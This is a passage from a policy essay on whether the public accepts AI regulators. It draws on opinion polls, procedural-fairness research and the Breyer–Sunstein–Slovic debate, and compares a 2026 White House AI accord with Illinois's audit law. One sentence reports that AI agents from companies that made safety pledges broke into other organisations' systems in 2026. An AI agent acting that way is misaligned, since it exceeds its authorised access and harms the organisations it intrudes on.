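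Independent experts came first when Navigator asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI. Experts from outside the government and the industry were chosen by 48%, a new federal agency by a third, and AI companies by 21%, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. A Gallup survey found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Scientists in general also have a much better reputation than technology leaders. *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

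But Navigator's respondents could each choose three options, and about half still left the experts out. Results also depend heavily on which options are listed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that asked who should oversee AI but did not offer independent experts as an option. The technology industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress. Some of the voters who chose the industry may have meant that it should fix the problems it created, not that they trusted it to do so.

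People can want more regulation from a government they distrust without contradicting themselves. Only a government can force a company to do something, and people who trust the company even less may accept government regulation for that reason. In the USC survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies "at all" to do what is best for society in developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government.

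These polls measure people's confidence in an authority, but they don't directly measure its sociological legitimacy, which is whether people accept its right to decide. A voter may think the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is incompetent and still accept its order to withdraw a chatbot. To measure acceptance, pollsters would have to ask about actual decisions, including ones the respondent dislikes.

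### Surveys outside the United States

People in many other countries also want AI regulated, but they differ widely in how much they trust their governments to do it. In a study by the accounting firm KPMG, cited in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. The share of people confident in their government's ability to regulate it was 86% in China, 70% in India, 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. The Chinese figure may be unreliable because criticising the government there is risky.

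In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 55% of people in the median country trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. The figure was 89% in India, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Greeks had been through a debt crisis and years of austerity, so their answer may have had little to do with AI. Strong demand for rules therefore often, but not always, comes with weak trust in the rule-makers.

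### Procedural fairness

A fair procedure might persuade people to accept decisions from authorities they distrust. The best-known evidence comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. Many had dealt with the police or a court in the meantime. They cared about winning, but their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly. In Tyler's account, people look for a chance to tell their side, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment and signs that the officials mean well.

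Later experiments partly support Tyler. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work toward a target. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some gave it afterwards, and some never gave it. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the target thought it fairer than those who were never asked.

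This result is worrying for normative legitimacy. An agency could hold a hearing after making up its mind and still win some acceptance from the people who spoke, even though they had no chance of changing the decision.

Field trials with police have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to normal practice or to a short script in which officers explained the test, invited questions and thanked the driver. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, though only a small minority returned the questionnaire. In a similar trial in Scotland, run by Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford, trust was, if anything, lower among drivers who received the new treatment.

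The strongest challenge to Tyler comes from Peter Esaiasson and colleagues in Sweden. In a large set of experiments published in 2019, they found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but that getting the decision they wanted mattered far more. On this evidence, a hearing won't lead many people to accept a decision that goes against them.

Applying Tyler's findings to AI regulation takes some guesswork, because the Chicagoans he studied had met a police officer or judge in person. Hardly anyone meets an AI regulator, and most people learn of its decisions from the news. Developers deal with regulators directly, so fair treatment may do more to make OpenAI cooperate with an investigation than to reassure the public.

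### Experiments with public algorithms

In a 2020 experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions about the European Union's budget made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say (input legitimacy). They rated the procedure and the results about equally whether politicians decided alone or with AI, but tended to regard decisions by the AI system alone as illegitimate.

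Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch scholar of public administration, tested how access to an algorithm and explanations of its decisions affect trust. Participants read about an algorithm involved in refusing a visa or in flagging somebody for welfare fraud. Some learned that outsiders could inspect the algorithm, and some received an explanation of its decision. The explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the official in charge, but the effects differed between the visa and welfare cases. The result is evidence against the idea that publishing code is enough. It also suggests that Ofqual could have gained some trust by telling English students in 2020 why it had lowered their grades, though few would have been satisfied.

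Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu told online workers about an algorithm that decided who qualified for better-paid tasks. Workers rated it as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was heavily biased against some groups. Public approval is therefore a poor test of whether an algorithm is fair.

Researchers have paid much less attention to independence, although people ask for it in polls. In a direct experiment, researchers would describe a regulator that suspends a popular chatbot, and vary who investigated the chatbot, whether users could object beforehand and whether the regulator gave reasons. They would need to recruit both users and non-users, since only users would lose access.

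### The dispute over fear

The public's wish for expert oversight raises the old question of how far experts should give way to public fear. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) for insulating experts from that fear. In his view, alarm spreads from the public to Congress and then to agencies, which spend large sums on small risks and neglect bigger ones.

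Breyer's main example was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil 70 days a year. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days and cost $9.3 million, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small corps of senior civil servants, protected from politics, to compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save the most lives.

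The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that frightened people think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how likely it is. He relies partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For a loss of $20, the amounts were $1 and $18, which reflected the odds much better. Sunstein wants officials to weigh costs and benefits before they act on the public's fears, but he doesn't want them to ignore the public.

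The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks the public often notices things that experts leave out. In one study he described, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people also cared, reasonably, about whether a hazard could kill many people at once, whether those exposed had agreed to it and whether they had any control over it.

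*Fear of Democracy*, a 2006 critique of Sunstein by Slovic, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and two others, argued that people's views of danger depend on their idea of a good society. Someone who values free enterprise tends to doubt environmental risks, because admitting them would justify restrictions on business. Experts who dismiss such views as errors may therefore be overruling people's values without noticing. Sunstein replied that a democracy should respect people's values but need not respect their factual mistakes, and that many of these disagreements are about facts.

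Some evidence supports Kahan's view that facts alone won't settle the matter. In 2009 he and others gave some of their 1,862 American participants balanced information about nanotechnology, which few people knew much about. Those who favoured free markets and traditional authority became more likely to see benefits, while those with egalitarian views became more likely to see risks.

Breyer's proposal also suits AI less well than it suits toxic waste. His civil servants would compare risks using decades of data on cancer and accidents. No such data exist for the most powerful AI systems, and experts disagree widely about whether those systems could cause a catastrophe. Many of the people who know them best work for the companies that sell them. An insulated panel would still be useful, but many of the judgments it had to make would look like value judgments.

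### A ban after two deaths

Suppose 40 water companies in one American state let AI agents control their pumps. During a heatwave, an agent misreads a sensor and shuts off a town's water for nine hours, and two elderly residents die. Television shows people queuing for bottled water. Ten days later the state legislature bans AI agents from running water supplies.

Human operators caused ten dangerous shut-offs a year across the state before the agents were introduced, and the agents have caused four a year. Breyer's civil servants would point out that the ban would probably add about six shut-offs a year, some of them fatal. They would probably keep the agents and require a human to confirm any decision to cut off a town. Sunstein would expect the legislators to have focused on the two deaths and overlooked the shut-offs that human operators used to cause.

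This argument is strong, but it overlooks the risk of a shared failure. All 40 companies use the same AI model, so one bad update could cut off the whole state on the same day. Ten careless operators in ten different towns could not do that, and two quiet years are little evidence that the agents won't. Slovic's lay people would see this risk sooner than an expert who counted shut-offs per year. Sunstein could fairly answer that a good engineer would see it too, since engineers have studied common-cause failures for decades.

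Kahan would add that residents may not want a distant company's software to run their water, even if it makes fewer mistakes, and they are entitled to that preference. But some may object because they wrongly believe the agents fail more often than people did, and they might change their minds if they knew the figures. A legislature that acts within ten days has no way to tell the two groups apart.

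A six-month ban would be easier to defend than a permanent one. It would lead to about three extra shut-offs, but it would give engineers time to find out whether one update could stop every pump, and residents time to hear the figures and decide how much they mind. On this evidence, a permanent ban would be a mistake, no matter how many people demanded it.

### Whether anger makes a decision illegitimate

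The ban might be right even if the legislature gave in to a mob, as the water companies would probably say it did, because a ban with an ugly motive can still have good evidence behind it. Whether a decision deserves acceptance depends partly on its motive, but also on the evidence, the procedure and whether the measure is proportionate to the danger.

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without more data. Outrage over the affair revived a stalled drug bill, which both houses of Congress passed unanimously in 1962.

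The law's best-known rule required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. But Congress had plenty of evidence for the rule, because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. When the agency later reviewed about 3,400 products already on sale, it found that about 1,000 did not work. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had greatly reduced the number of new drugs. This is a serious objection to how far the law went, but Congress still had good grounds for demanding proof that drugs worked.

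Oversight decisions made without public anger can be much worse than those made under it. The Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 with no public outcry over who was checking the aircraft, after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After an inquiry, a committee of the House of Representatives blamed both Boeing's conduct and the agency's weak oversight.

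Motive still matters in some cases. If the legislators in the water story had banned one company's agents because its chief executive had criticised the governor, the ban would be retaliation, even if the agents were faulty. Motive also matters when officials hide it, because people cannot check a decision against its reasons if those reasons are made up. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked the Trump administration's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The court accepted that the government could ask the question but found that the reason officials had given was contrived.

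By this standard, anger did not undermine California's suspension of Cruise or Italy's block on ChatGPT, because both authorities published legal grounds that outsiders could check. A ban on AI systems over November's faulty routers would have failed the standard for lack of evidence, however politely officials imposed it.

### The White House accord and Illinois's audits

Two American arrangements of 2026 were meant to provide the independent checks that people ask for in polls. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

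Illinois enacted a law in July that requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models do not require them.

| | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, with civil penalties |
| Start | Companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 at the earliest |
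| Who hires the auditor | The company | The company |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work | Whether the company obeys the law and whether its controls ensure that it does |
| What the public can read | No promise to publish | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

The accord has little input legitimacy. Trump is an elected president, but Congress did not vote on the accord and the public had no say in it. An official task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has until about the start of February 2027 to consult consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The people it consults will be heard after the companies have made their promises, much like the students in Lind's experiment who spoke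 once the target was fixed.

Its procedure is also weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards together, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's four leaders, also chairs the FTC, which is investigating some of the same companies. He must help keep America ahead in AI while deciding whether to act against its leading developers.

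The best argument for the accord is that it takes effect quickly. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would have auditors by the end of the month and would aim to hold board committee meetings by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Illinois's first audits are at least a year further off. The signatories also left room for later "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

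Amodei's description is more accurate. Many of the same companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and their agents still broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The heads of Microsoft and AMD were at the White House but did not sign the new accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

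Illinois does better on input and procedure. Elected legislators passed its bill by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The auditor must have expertise in AI safety and no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that doesn't depend on the audit's result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the developer must give the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs.

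The Illinois law forbids auditors from doing other work for the developers they audit. This addresses a well-known failure in accounting. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by annoying its client. Enron collapsed the next year after a huge accounting fraud. Under the Illinois law, developers still choose their own auditors, so they can replace a strict one with a more agreeable one.

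The audit is also limited to checking whether a large developer follows its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law requires it to write and publish. The law lists subjects the plan must cover, but a developer that promises little on each will find the plan easy to follow. A clean audit would therefore not mean that a model is safe, though a company's advertising could easily give that impression.

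Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and trade groups criticised it. Critics of the industry may take that support as a sign of regulatory capture, and they could be right, because large companies can afford audits and may hope that a mild law will prevent a harsher one. But a company that already checks its models would also support a sensible law. The first published audit reports will be better evidence than the list of supporters, especially if any contain bad news.

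### Citizens' assemblies

Both arrangements leave ordinary people out of the details. A citizens' assembly tries to include them by choosing people at random, giving them time with experts and asking for their recommendations. In early 2024 the Belgian government brought 60 residents together over three weekends to discuss the European Union's approach to AI.

In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, spent five days considering whether accuracy or explanation matters more when the more accurate AI system's decisions cannot be explained. Most jurors chose accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, since a sick person mainly wants to get better. They gave much more weight to explanation in dealing with offenders and in hiring, where a rejected applicant wants to know what she did wrong.

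This supports Slovic and Kahan, because officials could not have learned from error rates how people weigh an explanation against a correct diagnosis. It also supports Sunstein, because the jurors reached their views after days of evidence rather than in the week after a disaster. In the water case, an assembly could tell the legislature whether residents would accept more shut-offs in return for human operators.

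Random selection gives an assembly some input legitimacy, but nobody elected its members, and 60 people can't represent every opinion in a country. The procedure is good because members have time and discuss the question openly. The usual problem is results, since governments can ignore what the members recommend. The organisers also have a lot of influence because they choose the question and the experts. In 2023, Meta ran a forum on chatbots with Stanford University, with more than 1,500 participants in four countries. A company can learn a lot from such a forum, but it will seldom ask participants whether it should be allowed to release the product at all.

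### Systems that nobody notices

Regulators who respond to public fear are likely to focus on the systems that people can see. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used an automated system to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the cases that the system had decided by itself and found no fraud in 93% of them. By then, the state had taken wages and tax refunds from many of the accused, and some had gone bankrupt. These harms produced no footage for television news, and the system ran for almost two years.

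People do care about such systems when asked. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey in which fewer than one in ten respondents would let an unsupervised AI system make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. About half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted AI to have no part in it. But a person who loses a job because of a scoring program usually doesn't know the program exists.

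The new arrangements do little about this. The White House accord covers the most advanced models and dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and the Illinois audits cover catastrophic risks. It is reasonable to start there, because a failure could do enormous harm and older laws already cover some of the less visible harms. American lenders, for instance, must tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit, even if a computer made the decision. But most job applicants in the United States have no similar right to learn why a program filtered them out.
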